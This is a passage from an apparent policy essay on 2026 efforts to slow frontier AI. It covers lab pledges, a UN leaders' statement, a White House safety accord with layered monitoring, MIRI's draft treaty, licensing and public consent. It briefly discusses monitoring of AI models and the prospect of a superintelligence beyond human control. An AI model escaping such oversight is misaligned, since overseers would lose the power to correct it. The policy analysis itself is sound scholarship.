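Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but they had not agreed on what that meant. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that a limit could apply to models' abilities, to computing power or to how companies divide their resources. The companies would also need a way to check one another's compliance. They would need the government's approval too, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

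World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations later that month. On 21 September the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reached certain capabilities.

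Neither the United States nor China signed. The next day President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told the General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". China's foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". On 23 September, as Aguirre describes, Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that week on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Trump still opposed working with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

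On 29 September, the White House obtained a voluntary accord instead of a law from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

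#### Restraint since September

Anthropic has done some of what it asked for. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but it is about a ninth of the shortest slowdown he hoped for.

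The Future of Life Institute considers Anthropic the worst offender in the race to build self-improving AI. It points out that in 2026 the company dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development, and that its AI now writes over 90 percent of the company's code. The criticism is partisan, but the dropped promise shows how easily a company can withdraw a commitment that no law enforces.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and control over the pace of development. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop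 the next one.

Such a wait would allow at most four to six generations of models a year, but would not limit how much more capable each generation could be. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman address that problem in a memo published the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would require companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That is close to Yampolskiy's first premise, although they do not conclude that nobody should ever build such an AI.

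### Would rivals carry on?

Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The MIRI researchers accept that a partial ban would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

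Whether a government has a reason to race depends largely on whether it thinks people can control a superintelligence. If control is impossible, the country that builds one first gains nothing, and every government is better off if nobody builds one. If control is possible, the winner might gain a lasting military advantage, and a government that stopped would be at its rivals' mercy. Trump's remark about winning assumes control is possible. Governments can change their minds, and Singer thinks China's position may shift if its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

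Even two governments that wanted to stop would suspect each other of cheating. The MIRI draft therefore lets each check on the other with its own intelligence agencies instead of relying on an international inspector. The agencies could monitor buildings full of chips, but they would find it much harder to learn what a few hundred researchers were working on. Singer describes the science of checking such agreements as "nascent".

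### Smaller systems

Better methods could make a limit on computing useless. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years from now, so its developers would no longer need permission. Eventually an ordinary home computer might be enough.

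The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The researchers dislike doing so, but see no alternative if the ban is to last for decades. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. But a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of seven. A ban on computing and research could therefore delay superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, but nobody could guarantee how long.

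### Copies of a safe system

Yampolskiy reproduces the argument that a safe design does not stay safe if other people can alter copies of it. Companies already publish some models for anyone to download, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about users customising them until few safeguards are left. Changing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training one, so the change could easily fall below the MIRI draft's limits.

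This is a serious problem for licensing because a regulator approves the version of a model it has tested, but the public may be exposed to a version that someone else has altered. The regulator could bar companies from publishing their most capable models, which would stop casual tampering but not theft.

A ban avoids the problem only while it lasts. If researchers eventually found a safe design and governments lifted the ban, people could alter that design too. The MIRI researchers seem to recognise this, because they suggest waiting for strong controls on misuse and proliferation as well as a solution to alignment. They also suggest that a single, internationally monitored project do the work. Even then, somebody would have to keep controlling who could copy and change the system.

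### Power and lost benefits

A ban could itself give a few people too much power. Governments would track chips and researchers, and the United States and China could each veto changes to the rules for everyone else. The MIRI researchers reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison applies only if somebody can control a superintelligence; otherwise, the case for accepting intrusive monitoring has to rest on the danger of extinction or the loss of human authority. The researchers suggest narrow monitoring powers supervised by several countries.

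Rules short of a ban could also concentrate power. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford audits that would ruin small ones. Applying the rules only above a computing threshold would exempt most small developers. But raising the threshold would increase the risk that dangerous models fall outside the rules, especially as small models improve.

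The MIRI draft would stop developers from building better general AI systems, perhaps for decades, though it would not abolish today's AI. Patients would lose any treatments that narrow AI could not discover, and that loss would grow the longer the ban lasted.

### Licensing instead of a ban

Licensing and mandatory standards would let development continue if companies met certain conditions. How much this would differ from a ban depends on whether the government must prove a system dangerous or the company must prove it safe. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Aguirre, by contrast, wants every country to license AI systems and require companies to guarantee, before both development and release, that the systems are safe and controllable.

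| Proposal | What would stop a company from going ahead? |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Its own decision, after audits and board oversight |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court persuaded that catastrophe is imminent |
| Aguirre's licensing | Failure to guarantee safety and control |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Lack of approval for advanced AI, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above the computing limit, or restricted research |

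Nobody can calculate the risk of a superintelligence, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose. If the government had to prove imminent danger, it could rarely block a system in time. If a company had to prove safety, licensing would amount to a ban until somebody solved the control problem. Licensing weaker systems is different from banning them, because a company can test them and a regulator can approve some and refuse others.

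Well-designed licensing could therefore answer much of the safety argument. It would have to cover training and internal use as well as release, and the regulator would need the power to stop a project before it was too late.

The consent argument is harder to answer this way, because a safety regulator decides whether a system is safe enough, not whether people want to live with it. Amodei hopes that a slower pace will give society time to deliberate, and writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But people could have a say in how a superintelligence is used without having any say in whether it is built. Van de Poel's conditions require approval by democratically legitimate bodies, which an auditor's report cannot provide.

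A legislature could add that approval by keeping the decision about superintelligence for itself and leaving the technical judgment to the regulator. This would not satisfy someone who thinks each person must consent, but it could satisfy someone who accepts a fair and reversible public decision. The voluntary accord satisfies neither, since only the president and six companies agreed to it.

The MIRI draft would stop companies from imposing the risk while it was in force, but it does not settle who could later accept that risk on everyone's behalf. None of its suggested conditions for lifting the ban requires the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. A council of the United States and China could therefore decide that superintelligence had become safe and let somebody build it without asking the rest of the world. The institution the 22 leaders proposed in September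 could at least bring other countries into the discussion first, but their statement does not give it the power to refuse permission.
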